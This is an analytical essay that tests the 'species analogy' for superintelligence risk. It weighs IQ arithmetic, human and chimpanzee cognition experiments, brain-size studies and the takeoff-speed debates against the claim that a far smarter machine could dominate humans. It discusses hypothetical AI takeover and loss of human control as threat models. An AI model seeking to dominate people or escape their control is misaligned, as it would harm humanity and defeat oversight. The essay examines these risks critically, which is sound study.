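# Would a mind far smarter than ours have a different kind of advantage? The comparison with humans and other species

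## The claim, and what an IQ of 1500 could mean

Humans decide where chimpanzees and gorillas may live, whether anyone may hunt them and how much forest they keep. Many writers on artificial intelligence infer that a machine far more intelligent than humans would have roughly the same power over us. This argument is called the species analogy, and such a machine is usually called a superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the word familiar, defined it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

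The idea predates the book. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that, since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine would design better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reprints the passage, including Good's proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

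Bostrom supplied the best-known comparison with animals. In a 2015 radio interview, he attributed human power over other animals to intelligence and said of machines more intelligent than people that "those machines also could be very powerful relative to us" (quoted in Brock 2026, *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*). His example was the gorilla, whose fate depends on what humans do. The New Yorker's profile of him, *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, reports the same comparison of two primates, "one species dominating the planet and the other at the edge of annihilation".

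### The argument in premises

Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Humans dominate other species, the apes included.
2. They do so because they are more intelligent.
3. A machine could exceed humans in intelligence by as much as humans exceed apes, or by more.
4. A gap in intelligence of that size gives the more intelligent side power over the other, whoever the two sides are.
5. So such a machine could dominate humans.

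Speakers usually leave out the fourth step, but the conclusion does not follow without it. The first two premises describe a single case, and the fourth step is needed to extend the lesson to a different pair. The conclusion is also only about what a machine "could" do. The argument does not address whether a machine with that power would be inclined to use it.

The second premise is ambiguous. "More intelligent" may refer to one human brain compared with one ape brain, or to everything that a human society knows and can organise. The blogger Scott Alexander addresses the difference in his *Superintelligence FAQ* of 2016, which uses lions where Bostrom uses gorillas. He writes that human civilisation has total control over lions, but that a lone human among a pack of them, with no materials for building anything, would die at once. He answers that a superintelligence would not be in the lone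 human's position, because it could manipulate all of human civilisation. He may be right, but he is conceding that raw intelligence alone did not beat the lions.

Eight bodies of evidence bear on the premises.

| Evidence | Premise under test | What would weaken the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Humans and chimpanzees on the same tasks | Humans dominate because of intelligence (2) | A small gap before schooling and culture have done their work |
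| Species that live side by side | A gap in intelligence brings power (4) | Cleverer species that often lose out |
| Explorers cut off from local knowledge | Humans dominate because of intelligence (2) | Able people who starve where the locals live well |
| Language and science | A machine could open an equally large gap (3) | A step that can happen only once |
| The Spanish conquests | Humans dominate because of intelligence (2) | Lopsided power between peoples of equal innate intelligence |
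| Exceptionally gifted people | A gap in intelligence brings power (4) | Very high ability that yields little extra power |
| Chess, Go and weather forecasting | A gap in intelligence brings power (4) | Extra skill that buys less and less |
| AI systems of 2025 and 2026 | Both the size of the gap (3) and its effect (4) | Superhuman results in one field with small effects elsewhere |

People seldom state these steps so openly in public debate. For *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) collected 463 transcripts of the Lex Fridman podcast, on which many prominent AI researchers and executives have appeared. They used three language models to break the guests' statements about AI into premises and conclusions. About 96 percent of the chains of reasoning depended on at least one unstated premise. On the risk of human extinction, the models found 26 optimistic conclusions and 43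 pessimistic ones. Truong and colleagues paired every optimistic chain with every pessimistic one and looked for the earliest point of conflict. In 37 percent of the 1,072 pairs that really disagreed, that point was a claim about cause and effect. Forecasts accounted for 27 percent, claims about present or past facts for 19 percent, definitions for 17 percent and moral judgements for barely 1 percent. Definitions made up less than 4 percent of the premises in these chains, so they were the earliest point of conflict far more often than their number would suggest.

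In the study's worked example, as the models render it, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy forecasts that surviving humans might live under superintelligent systems "like animals in a zoo", while the AI researcher Yann LeCun holds that intelligence does not in itself lead to a desire for domination. Yampolskiy is describing an outcome, while LeCun is talking about motive, which the species analogy leaves out. Yampolskiy's case rests on premises other than the analogy, above all that nobody can control a superintelligence. The study traces their disagreement to whether designers can control how an AI behaves. It covers the guests of one podcast and did not set out to examine the ape comparison, but it suggests that people often use the comparison to illustrate a conclusion they have already reached on other grounds.

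### Three senses of "qualitative"

Writers who use the analogy often add that the machine's advantage would be qualitative, or different in kind. A quantitative advantage would mean doing the same things faster, more cheaply, more often or with fewer errors. "Qualitative advantage" has at least three meanings, and a writer can switch between them without anyone noticing.

In the first sense, one side solves problems that the other cannot solve at all. No chimpanzee will calculate a satellite's orbit, however long it has. In the second, one side acts in ways that the other cannot understand. A gorilla that watches surveyors mark out a road cannot grasp what will follow. In the third, one side has no effective defence against the other.

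Being unable to understand others is different from being powerless against them. A mathematician may prove a theorem that her neighbours could neither prove nor follow, but this gives her no power over them. City rats understand nothing of how people make and distribute poison, yet their wariness of unfamiliar food protects many of them, and they remain in the cities. A householder who wakes to find ten armed burglars in the hall understands the situation perfectly but has no defence. The burglars' advantage is total, even though it comes from a quantitative difference in numbers and weapons.

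Alexander's account of the lions treats two of the senses as one. He writes that tigers have only a quantitative advantage over lions, since they are perhaps a little bigger and stronger, and that enough lions could probably overpower them. Humans, he says, are playing a different game, "one that no lion will ever be able to respond to or even comprehend". But having no defence against something is different from being unable to comprehend it, and dominance, the conclusion of the species analogy, requires only that the weaker side has no defence. A machine might therefore dominate people using only methods they could in principle understand. It might also do much that is beyond their understanding and still not dominate them.

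### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

*Superintelligence 5*, a summary written for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, describes his three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. At a thousand times human speed, it would do nearly three years of thinking in a day. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It does best on tasks that divide into parts, and adding members or organising them better improves it. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much better at thinking, and it can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot. Bostrom explains this form by analogy with the difference between humans and other animals.

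In Scientific American's examples, a team of geniuses at Einstein's level would be a collective superintelligence, and a mind that arrived at general relativity within an hour of first thinking about the problem would be a quantitative one.

Speed and numbers are quantitative advantages, at least at first. A gorilla that thought a thousand times faster would presumably still think a gorilla's thoughts. Only quality superintelligence has, by definition, a qualitative advantage in the first sense, the ability to solve what others cannot. The species analogy is therefore primarily an argument about quality superintelligence.

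Bostrom distinguishes what each form can do directly from what it can do by first building something else, and he thinks any of the three could eventually produce the other two. A fast enough mind of human quality could use its extra centuries to design a better one. Its quantitative lead would then become a qualitative one, if more thinking can solve the design problem. He expects large leads partly because of hardware. According to the summary, he puts electronic components at ten million times faster than neurons and signals between them at about two million times faster. Software adds further advantages because an owner can copy a digital mind exactly, edit it easily and let it share memories with its copies.

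How far speed and numbers help depends on the task. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only somewhat sooner than one. But *Superintelligence 5* says it is not obvious how to multiply the quality of a mind by a particular factor, or how search speed would grow with a measure such as IQ.

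### Why 1500 is not a score

People still put numbers on quality. Someone might describe a future machine as having an IQ of 1500, for example. Knowing how test makers construct the scale helps show what this could mean.

They give the test to a sample of people chosen to resemble the population, often a few thousand, and rank the results. They then convert the ranks into scores that follow the normal curve, the familiar bell shape, with a mean of 100 and, on most tests, a standard deviation of 15. The standard deviation is a measure of spread, and about two thirds of people fall within one of it on either side of the mean. The distance of any score from the mean, in standard deviations, is

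z = (IQ − 100) / 15

and the area under the curve beyond z is the share of people who score higher. An IQ of 130 gives z = 2, which about one person in 44 exceeds. At 145 it is about one in 740, and at 160 about one in 32,000.

For 1500 the formula gives z = 1400 / 15, or 93.3. So far out, a standard approximation for the area beyond z is

P ≈ e^(−z²/2) / (z√(2π))

For an IQ of 1500, z²/2 is about 4,356, and the probability is about 10^−1894. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, far too few to make up a population likely to include one such person. The highest scorer among the 8 billion people alive would be about one in 8 billion, which corresponds to z = 6.3 and an IQ of about 195. Even that figure is an extrapolation, because a sample of a few thousand people can't show how a test performs at one in a billion.

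The IQ scale has no unit of intelligence. Scores mark places in a ranking, so an IQ of 1500 does not mean fifteen times as intelligent as the average person. Older tests for children did use a ratio, the child's mental age divided by their real age and multiplied by 100. By that formula, a ten-year-old with an IQ of 1500 would perform like a typical 150-year-old, but nobody has lived that long, so there is nothing to compare the child with. An IQ of 1500 is therefore not a measurement, and the phrase just means "far smarter".

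Bostrom makes much the same point with a bigger number. *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of the sixth chapter of his book, reports his remark about an AI with an IQ of 6,455, roughly 424 standard deviations above the mean. According to the summary, nobody could really conceive what such a machine could do, and it might consist only of special-purpose algorithms for answering intelligence-test questions. The summary is loose (it puts the average IQ at around 90), but its general point is that a huge score would show that the machine was good at the test, and might not show anything more.

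Alexander uses IQ-like numbers differently, in a thought experiment, and he warns in capitals that "THIS IS NOT HOW IQ ACTUALLY WORKS". His invented scale puts rats at 10, chimpanzees at 30, average humans at 100 and Einstein at 200. He argues that these spacings are probably wrong, because evolution took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimpanzees and only about five million to get from chimpanzees to humans, with minor changes to the brain. So he offers a second scale, with rats at 30, chimpanzees at 60, average humans at 98 and Einstein at 100. He uses the two scales to show how much a forecast of machine progress depends on the spacing. If machines gain two points a year, they need 35 years to get from chimpanzee to average human on the first scale and 19 on the second.

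The two scales also show how little an IQ of 1500 would convey, even if everyone agreed to treat it as a meaningful score. On the first scale, a chimpanzee is 70 points below the average human, and a machine at 1500 would be twenty steps of that size above. On the second, the chimpanzee is 38 points below, and the machine would be about thirty-seven of those smaller steps above. We can't tell from the number 1500 which scale is right.

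On the second scale, which Alexander finds more plausible, superintelligence arrives in 2060 and is as far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond a "village idiot". His figures put it at 110 points. That is 12 points above the average human, less than a third of the gap between chimpanzee and human. Yet he suggests that this machine might have the same kind of qualitative advantage over people that people have over lions. Improving at two points a year, his machines would take until 2073 to be as far above the average human as the average human is above a chimpanzee. The numbers are invented, so this refutes nothing about real machines, but it shows that "smarter than Einstein" and "as far above us as we are above apes" are separate claims, and premise 3 depends on the larger one.

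### Whether the argument needs a single scale

A more basic objection is that rats, apes, humans and machines can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue this at length in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no natural way to list and weight them. One model of intelligence might give a system an overall score of 3.56, and another, about as plausible, might give it a very different score. Even someone who says only that intelligence is growing exponentially assumes that it is a single quantity.

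Chilson and Schwitzgebel also explain why IQ tests in particular are a poor measure of AI. In humans, skill at the puzzles may go along with a wider set of abilities, but that correlation doesn't justify inferring the same abilities in something built differently. Language models already score above the human average on such tests, and this alone doesn't show that they match people in general. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain what they call strange intelligence, superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, with errors that few humans would make. They also caution sceptics that one absurd mistake doesn't prove a machine lacks intelligence, any more than optical illusions prove that people do.

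Brock makes a related complaint about the gorilla comparison. He asks which of the animal's properties speakers are attributing to the software, and how anyone established that it has them. He writes that the comparison supplies "a picture of helplessness" but leaves out which capacities would put humans in that position and how a machine would turn them into power over people who resist. His essay is a polemic against podcast guests, and he allows that serious definitions exist, including Bostrom's working definition of intelligence as roughly a capacity for instrumental reasoning, or finding means to ends. But his question still applies to premise 4, which speakers tend to skip. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, which reconstructs Bostrom's argument premise by premise, also identifies the treatment of the nature of intelligence as the argument's biggest problem.

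Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are well known for arguing that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, accept the criticism but deny that it matters much. On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer "No" to the question *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?* They grant that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power and that abilities can run into bottlenecks. But they point out that animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, and there is still "a clear and qualitative gap between us and the chimpanzees". They argue that a similar gap could open between machines and people.

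They are right as a matter of logic, as a toy example shows. Suppose each mind has a score for each of two abilities. A has 9 and 7, B has 3 and 2, and C has 12 and 1. A beats B on both, so A is ahead however the abilities are weighted, and we don't need a single scale to say so. Whether A or C is ahead depends on the weights. With equal weights, A leads by 16 to 13, but if the first ability counts three times as much as the second, C leads by 37 to 34. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, with its "virtually all domains of interest", describes a machine that compares to humans nearly as A compares to B, while a strange intelligence compares to humans as C compares to A.

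The dispute over scales thus becomes a dispute over profiles of ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think a mixed profile is much more likely than across-the-board superiority, as long as machines and brains differ in architecture. If they are right, that counts against premise 3 as Bostrom's definition frames it. But it is less reassuring than it seems, because a machine would not need to beat people at everything to leave them without a defence, just as bats' far better ability to interpret sonar has given them little protection from humans. The machine would need to be better at the abilities that decide a conflict, and to have no weaknesses that its opponents could exploit.

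## Humans and chimpanzees tested on the same tasks

An adult human can do far more than an adult chimpanzee, but other people taught the human much of it. Premise 2 of the species analogy, that humans dominate because they are more intelligent, is easiest to defend if a large gap between individual humans and chimpanzees exists before that teaching takes effect. Nobody can raise a child without culture to find out, so psychologists have compared very young children with apes and given adults of both species tasks where schooling should help little.

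### One set of tests for children and apes

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested two explanations of what sets humans apart. According to the general intelligence hypothesis, a bigger brain does everything better, from remembering and learning to planning ahead, so children should outdo apes by about the same margin on every kind of task. According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, humans have a special early talent for learning from other people and later use it to acquire most of their other abilities. There should then be an age at which children are no better than apes at dealing with objects but much better at dealing with people.

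The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The chimpanzees, ten years old on average, lived in sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, and the orangutans lived in a care centre in Indonesia. In a typical trial, an experimenter hid a reward in one of two or three places, and the child or ape chose one by putting a finger through a hole in a window. The physical tasks included following a hidden reward as it moved, choosing the larger of two quantities, using a noise to work out where the reward was, and fetching something with a stick. The social tasks included solving a puzzle after watching someone else do it, following a person's gaze, and working out what a person had tried and failed to do. Testing took three to five hours per participant, spread over several days.

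The table gives the average percentage of correct responses. Each domain has three scales, and the domain score is their average.

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical domain** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **Social domain** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
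| Theory of mind (reading goals and perceptions) | 65 | 40 | 36 |

On many tasks a participant who guessed would succeed one time in two or three, so the scores are useful for comparing the species but mean little on their own. Children and chimpanzees tied in the physical domain, ahead of the orangutans. In the social domain the children scored about twice as high as either ape species.

Results on individual tasks sometimes differed from the averages. 74 percent of the chimpanzees used a stick to get a reward that was out of reach, compared with only 23 percent of the children. The children were better at using a noise, or the changed shape of whatever covered a reward, to judge where it was. All three species were about equally good at pointing to ask for a reward.

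The gap between children and chimpanzees was by far the widest in social learning, a scale of only three trials. That scale accounts for about two thirds of the overall social gap. Without it, the children would lead by about 20 points instead of 38.

Herrmann and colleagues took the results as strong support for the cultural intelligence hypothesis, but they also mention that humans might be especially good at inferring hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. This could explain why the children also did better on the causal tasks that needed no tool.

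The study compared ten-year-old apes with toddlers, who had years of mental growth still to come. Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007) quotes the journal Science as explaining that the researchers deliberately chose an age at which children have about the same physical skills as chimpanzees and have not yet been changed by reading, arithmetic and school. The tie in the physical domain is therefore partly a result of how they picked the children, and it doesn't show that humans and chimpanzees in general are equally good with objects. The study shows that children who match chimpanzees on objects are far ahead of them socially. If humans simply had more of one general ability, these children should have matched the chimpanzees on both.

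That reply works against the general intelligence hypothesis, but it doesn't show how large the gap between adult humans and adult apes would be without culture. Children's brains mature during the same years in which adults are teaching them, and a test at one age can't separate the effects of maturation from those of teaching. Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human skills, but this is part of their hypothesis, and their data can't confirm it. The experiment also didn't fully exclude culture, since the children had been using language for about a year and the apes had grown up in close contact with human keepers.

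Humans also designed and gave the tests, which might have favoured the children. Herrmann and colleagues respond that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no sign that apes did better with a partner of their own species. The apes were also bolder than the children with unfamiliar people and objects, so shyness does not explain their low scores.

A more serious doubt is that the tests may be too coarse to measure the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 18 macaques and baboons and found that the monkeys did about as well as apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* makes a similar claim for ravens. These animals may be closer in ability than people suppose, or the tasks may be too easy to reveal the differences that matter.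 If the tasks are too easy, a tie between children and chimpanzees is weaker evidence that their abilities are similar.

Reindl, Beck and colleagues (2016), in *Young children spontaneously invent wild great apes' tool-use behaviours*, gave twelve problems based on the ways apes use tools to children aged two to three and a half. The children had the raw materials but saw no demonstration, and nobody told them they would need a tool. According to the magazine Archaeology, children invented the right behaviour in 11 of the 12 tasks. So young children can invent much of apes' tool use without being shown. The study doesn't show how much further they could go alone, because none of the problems was harder than the ones apes solve.

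### Memory and strategy in adults

Other experiments compare chimpanzees with human adults. The best known features Ayumu, a young chimpanzee at Kyoto University. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) describes how the researchers taught him and other chimpanzees to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the main test, five numerals appeared for a fraction of a second before white squares covered them, and the player had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals underneath. Guessing would succeed about once in 120 attempts.

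The researchers showed the numerals for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds. The shortest of these leaves no time to move the eyes around the screen. Nine university students got worse as the display got shorter, and so did Ayumu's mother, Ai. Ayumu's accuracy hardly changed, and at the two shorter durations he clearly beat the students. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than human adults. (Working memory is the information that a mind holds ready while it uses it.)

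Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, pointed out that Ayumu had practised for many sessions and the students had not practised at all. They put his accuracy at about 79 percent when the numerals were shown for 210 milliseconds, and two people matched it after practising. Cook and Wilson (2010) gave two students 15,000 practice trials. By the end the students were right in 100 and 98 percent of trials at 650 milliseconds, and the improvement carried over to 210 milliseconds. The blogger Jason Collins, who had once publicised the chimpanzee's victory, now withdraws that claim in *Humans 1, Chimps 0* and describes the two students' final level as superior to Ayumu's.

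Ayumu may still hold the record on another version of the task, in which all nine numerals stay visible until the player touches the first. Martin, Bhui and colleagues (2014) report in *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* that he was right more than 80 percent of the time after looking for about two thirds of a second, and that no human had yet shown the same speed and accuracy together. The result is impressive, but it comes from one animal with long training.

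Broader measures of working memory favour humans. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, reviewed the experiments and estimated that a chimpanzee can hold two items in mind, give or take one. The classic estimate for human adults is seven, give or take two. They put chimpanzees at the level of four- or five-year-old children. Their estimate is open to dispute because the figure of two began as an inference from how wild chimpanzees crack nuts. SEED Lab's *New study on chimpanzee working memory* quotes Christoph Voelter, whose team found that chimpanzees performed like seven-year-old children on a task that needs little training.

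Read and colleagues think that working memory capacity also affects what kinds of thought are possible. They suggest that recursive reasoning, which applies a step to its own result, needs more working memory than a chimpanzee has. An example is thinking about what Anna believes that Ben wants. If they are right, the quantitative difference of holding a few more items in mind produces a qualitative advantage, because humans can solve problems that chimpanzees can't solve at all. Their account also strengthens the objection to testing toddlers. Human working memory keeps growing until about puberty, so most of the difference would not yet have appeared at two and a half.

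Martin and colleagues mainly studied simple strategy games. Two chimpanzees sat at touch screens, and each chose left or right. The Matcher won if the choices agreed, and the Mismatcher won if they differed. Game theory predicts how often good players will choose each side in a Nash equilibrium, where neither player could gain by changing strategy alone.

Suppose that the Matcher earns *a* when both choose left and *b* when both choose right, and that the Mismatcher chooses right with probability *q*. The Matcher can then expect *a*(1 − *q*) from choosing left and *bq* from choosing right. If one of these were larger, the Matcher would always choose that side, and the Mismatcher could take advantage. In equilibrium they are therefore equal, which gives

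q = a / (a + b)

If the Matcher gets three times as much for a match on the left as for a match on the right, the Mismatcher should choose right 75 percent of the time. This prediction is strange because changing the Matcher's rewards alters only what the Mismatcher should do. In three games, the chimpanzees playing Mismatcher nevertheless came very close to the predicted frequencies, choosing right at rates of 0.50, 0.73 and 0.79 against predictions of 0.50, 0.75 and 0.80.

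Two groups of humans, one in Japan and one in Bossou, Guinea, played only the third game. They missed the predicted frequencies by 0.13 on average, compared with 0.02 for the chimpanzees. The chimpanzees had played many more rounds, but they were still closer to the predictions when Martin and colleagues counted only their first 400, the number the humans played. The groups also differed in that the chimpanzees had used touch screens in earlier experiments and played in mother-child pairs, while the humans were paired with strangers.

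Martin and colleagues also suggest that humans may have lost some skill at tracking opponents as their brains specialised in language. But no chimpanzee in the experiment played against a human, and an equilibrium strategy mostly keeps opponents from exploiting a player in one very simple contest. The humans also had to play without talking. Martin and colleagues expect humans to do better than other species in games that reward cooperation, where talking helps.

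Some writers use these results to argue that individual humans are not especially clever. *The Secret of Our Success* (Holmes, 2016) profiles the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who attributes human success to learning from others, "not to our raw brainpower". The article says that chimpanzees compare well even with human adults in working memory, speed and simple strategic games. The memory claim was already doubtful in 2016, and the game result is real but narrow. Henrich's argument is much stronger on imitation, where human children far outperform chimpanzees.

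### Copying with a rake

*Processes of social learning in the tool use of chimpanzees* (1993) reports an experiment that shows what the children were doing differently. The researchers put a desirable object out of reach of chimpanzees and two-year-old children and gave them a rake-like tool. Some watched a person use the tool in one way, and others watched a person use it in another. The children used whichever method they had seen, but the chimpanzees behaved the same whichever demonstration they had watched. The chimpanzees had still learned something, because they did better than those who saw no demonstration. They seem to have learned that the rake could bring the object closer and then worked out for themselves how to use it. Call and Tomasello, in *The social learning of tool use by orangutans (Pongo pygmaeus)*, ran a similar test on 16 orangutans, and the method shown made no difference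 to them either.

Later accounts usually describe one of the two methods as inefficient and conclude that children copied it faithfully while chimpanzees found a better way. The original summary supports the claim about children better than the claim about chimpanzees, since it reports only that the chimpanzees ignored the method. If the method was poor, though, ignoring it was more sensible than copying it. A child who copies everything will copy some bad techniques too, but the habit helps over generations because faithful copying preserves a technique long enough for someone to improve it, which is how cumulative culture begins.

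The rake experiment makes it less clear what "more intelligent" means in premise 2. Compared with the chimpanzees, the children relied less on their own problem-solving and more on someone else's. If relying on other people's solutions did more to give humans their power than solving problems alone, a machine that was only better at solving problems alone would not have the advantage that humans have over apes.

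### What the growth of the human brain implies

Human brains are roughly three times the size of those of great apes. They also have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzee brains, with the counts usually put at about 86 billion and 28 billion, though the chimpanzee figure is an estimate from brain size. The human and chimpanzee lineages split about six million years ago. Read and colleagues describe the structures of the two brains as comparable but warn that this doesn't rule out differences in kind.

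In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) conclude that human intelligence doesn't differ qualitatively from that of many other species, apart from complex language. They cite chimpanzees that shape tools for catching termites, crows that make hooks, and other signs of invention and inference in animals. But language is a large exception, since they also say that it made the great shared bodies of human knowledge possible, especially in its written form.

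Human brains are three times the size of chimpanzee brains, but humans are enormously more powerful. This contrast is the starting point for an argument about returns to intelligence, or how much extra success or power a given gain in intelligence brings. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats this as the main question about machines that could improve themselves. If such a machine uses its intelligence to become more intelligent, does each improvement lead to another, or do the gains soon shrink to nothing?

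He looks to human evolution for evidence. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy. Natural selection therefore favours more of it only while the extra tissue adds more to survival and reproduction than it costs. In symbols, a brain of size *s* tends to grow as long as

B′(s) > C′(s)

where B′ is the benefit of a little more brain and C′ is its cost. Brains in the human line grew until they were about three times the size of an ape's. So additional brain was still worth having at sizes well above an ape's. Had the benefits fallen off steeply, growth would have stopped early. Yudkowsky suspects that the benefit of extra tissue actually rose along the way, because evolution was also improving how brains were wired. If a modest biological change brought so much, he sees no reason to expect returns to fall off just above the human level.

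The argument explains why the brain kept growing even though it uses so much energy. But the formula measures benefit in surviving offspring, not power, and culture could also have raised that benefit. Holmes describes Henrich's view that once people had useful knowledge to pass on, a brain that was better at learning became more valuable, which led to more knowledge and still more selection for learning. On Henrich's view, the returns grew because there was more to learn, so a cleverer ape on its own would not have had those growing returns.

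The timing of humanity's rise is another difficulty for Yudkowsky's inference. About twelve thousand years ago, before farming, perhaps five million people were alive, with brains about as large as ours. Now there are about 8 billion, more than a thousand times as many, and humanity has gained almost all of its control over the planet since then. A bigger brain may have been necessary for this, but it can't be the whole reason, because brains did not grow during that period.

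Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, has a different objection to people who expect machines to make a sudden leap in ability, as humans seem to have done. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* describes their reasoning: our ancestors were once no more capable than chimpanzees, but within a geologically short time humans had language and science and dominated the world. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes Christiano's reply that chimpanzees did not survive by inventing technology, doing science or accumulating culture, and that the problems they faced had little to do with any of these. So it should be no surprise if some fairly simple changes to a chimpanzee would make it much better at them. Once such abilities helped survival, natural selection could improve them quickly.

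A good runner who has never learned to swim will swim much better after a month of lessons, because she had neglected swimming. Another month of training wouldn't necessarily improve her running as much. In Christiano's account, chimpanzees are good at being chimpanzees but had neglected technology, so the speed of the human advance is weak evidence about the returns to intelligence in general. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful from the start, which leaves fewer neglected abilities that could improve suddenly.

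The scores from Herrmann and colleagues fit Christiano's account fairly well. They based their physical tasks on the problems of finding food, which chimpanzees have always had to solve, and the children had no overall lead on these tasks. The children were far ahead in learning from others, which matters much more to humans than to chimpanzees. For the reasons already given, the children's age makes this weaker evidence than it looks.

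A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* accepts that simple changes to chimpanzees must have existed, since humans evolved, but asks whether AI developers would overlook similar changes. Christiano's argument depends on the answer. If developers spent years improving a system's scores on tests that missed some crucial ability, they could discover that ability late and get a sudden leap after all. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope rejects the analogy with human evolution more completely. Supporters of the analogy say that evolution slowly built human minds, which then learned far faster than evolution could change them, and that training might likewise produce an AI that outpaces its own training. Pope denies that human history gives any reason to expect this.

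Christiano's account explains how a small biological difference could have such lopsided results, but not why selection began to favour culture and technology in only one line of apes. It is also mainly about the speed of improvement, and a machine that improved steadily, without a leap, could still end up as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees.

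## Whether the smarter species usually dominates

Suppose a machine did become as much smarter than humans as humans are than chimpanzees. Premise 4 of the species analogy is that so large a gap brings power, and the evidence given for it is usually one pair of species. If the premise is true in general, it should also hold for pairs that don't include humans.

### Leopards and chimpanzees

The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* questions whether the smarter species usually dominates. Its author points out that chimpanzees live alongside leopards and lions, which fairly often kill them. Chimpanzees are presumably smarter, but they do not drive the big cats away or remake the landscape for their own purposes. The author knows of no general pattern in which smarter animals wipe out the species that threaten them, or in which the smartest species in an area controls all the others.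 The post cites no field studies, and its author claims no expertise and asks for corrections. It is best read as a challenge to find an example besides humans, and the commenters who argue with it do not name one.

Humans dominate thousands of species, including chimpanzees, lions, elephants and whales, but a longer list doesn't tell us which human trait matters, because humans are the dominant species in every pair. They differ from other animals in intelligence, language, hands, cooking and much else. Similarly, if a tall, left-handed, wealthy tennis player beats two hundred opponents, we learn that she is good at tennis, but not whether she wins because of her height, her left hand or her expensive coaches.

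### Brain size and survival

Biologists have compared many other species, but they mostly measure brains, which are only a rough guide to intelligence, and survival, which is much less than dominance. For centuries people have released animals where their species did not live before, and have recorded which populations lasted. *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments* (Sol, Bacher and colleagues, 2008) examined 446 such releases, covering 66 species of mammal. The animals established a lasting population in 343 of them.

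Large animals have large brains, so the researchers measured how far each species' brain departs from what its body size would predict:

relative brain size = log(actual brain mass) − log(expected brain mass)

When people released animals in new places, species were more likely to establish themselves if their brains were larger than expected from other species in the same order, such as rodents or carnivores. This remained true after the researchers allowed for the number of animals released and the range of habitats the species could use. The number released was an even clearer predictor than brain size.

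Absolute brain mass, however, made no difference. This complicates the result, because Sol and colleagues also cite work in which absolute brain size predicted cognitive ability among non-human primates better than relative brain size did, so relative brain size may not measure intelligence.

Earlier studies had found the same pattern in birds. *Smart Moves* (Amiel, Tingley and Shine, 2011) found it in amphibians and reptiles in six of the world's seven major biogeographic regions, all except Australasia. Fish don't seem to follow the pattern. *Brain size not important for invasive species*, in Practical Fishkeeping, describes an analysis of 133 introductions of 17 fish species in which relative brain size had no effect.

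Birds don't need large brains to colonize islands without human help. According to *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands*, the common colonists include pigeons and rails, which have small brains, as well as crows and parrots, which have large ones. Island birds do tend to have larger brains than their mainland relatives, but mostly because they evolved larger brains after they arrived.

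Two other studies are closer to the case of the leopard and the chimpanzee, because they involve predators. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* describes an experiment in which guppies bred for large or small brains were exposed to predators. The large-brained females survived 13.5 percent longer on average than the small-brained ones, but the large-brained males did no better than other males. *Predation risk in relation to brain size in alternative prey* reports on 486 small birds in Finland, where pygmy owls hunt them in winter. The owls' victims had somewhat smaller heads than the other birds, but only when the risk of predation was high.

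In all these studies, a larger brain improves the odds of survival modestly or not at all, which is at most a quantitative advantage. None of the large-brained species gained control over its neighbours, and the large-brained guppies still had to hide from predators. The studies therefore support only a weak version of premise 4, that intelligence is often useful. They can't refute the stronger version that the analogy depends on, because none of these animals differs from its neighbours as much as humans differ from chimpanzees.

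### Three hundred thousand years of one species

We can also test the link between intelligence and power by following one species over time. In a passage from *Better without AI* quoted in a comment on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, the writer David Chapman argues that humans became powerful far too late for innate intelligence to explain it. He writes that "for hundreds of thousands of years humans were not more powerful than chimpanzees". In his view, technologies that greatly increased human power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution. He thinks the Industrial Revolution almost certainly did not come from a rise in innate intelligence. He adds that nobody knows much about the role intelligence plays in developing science and technology.

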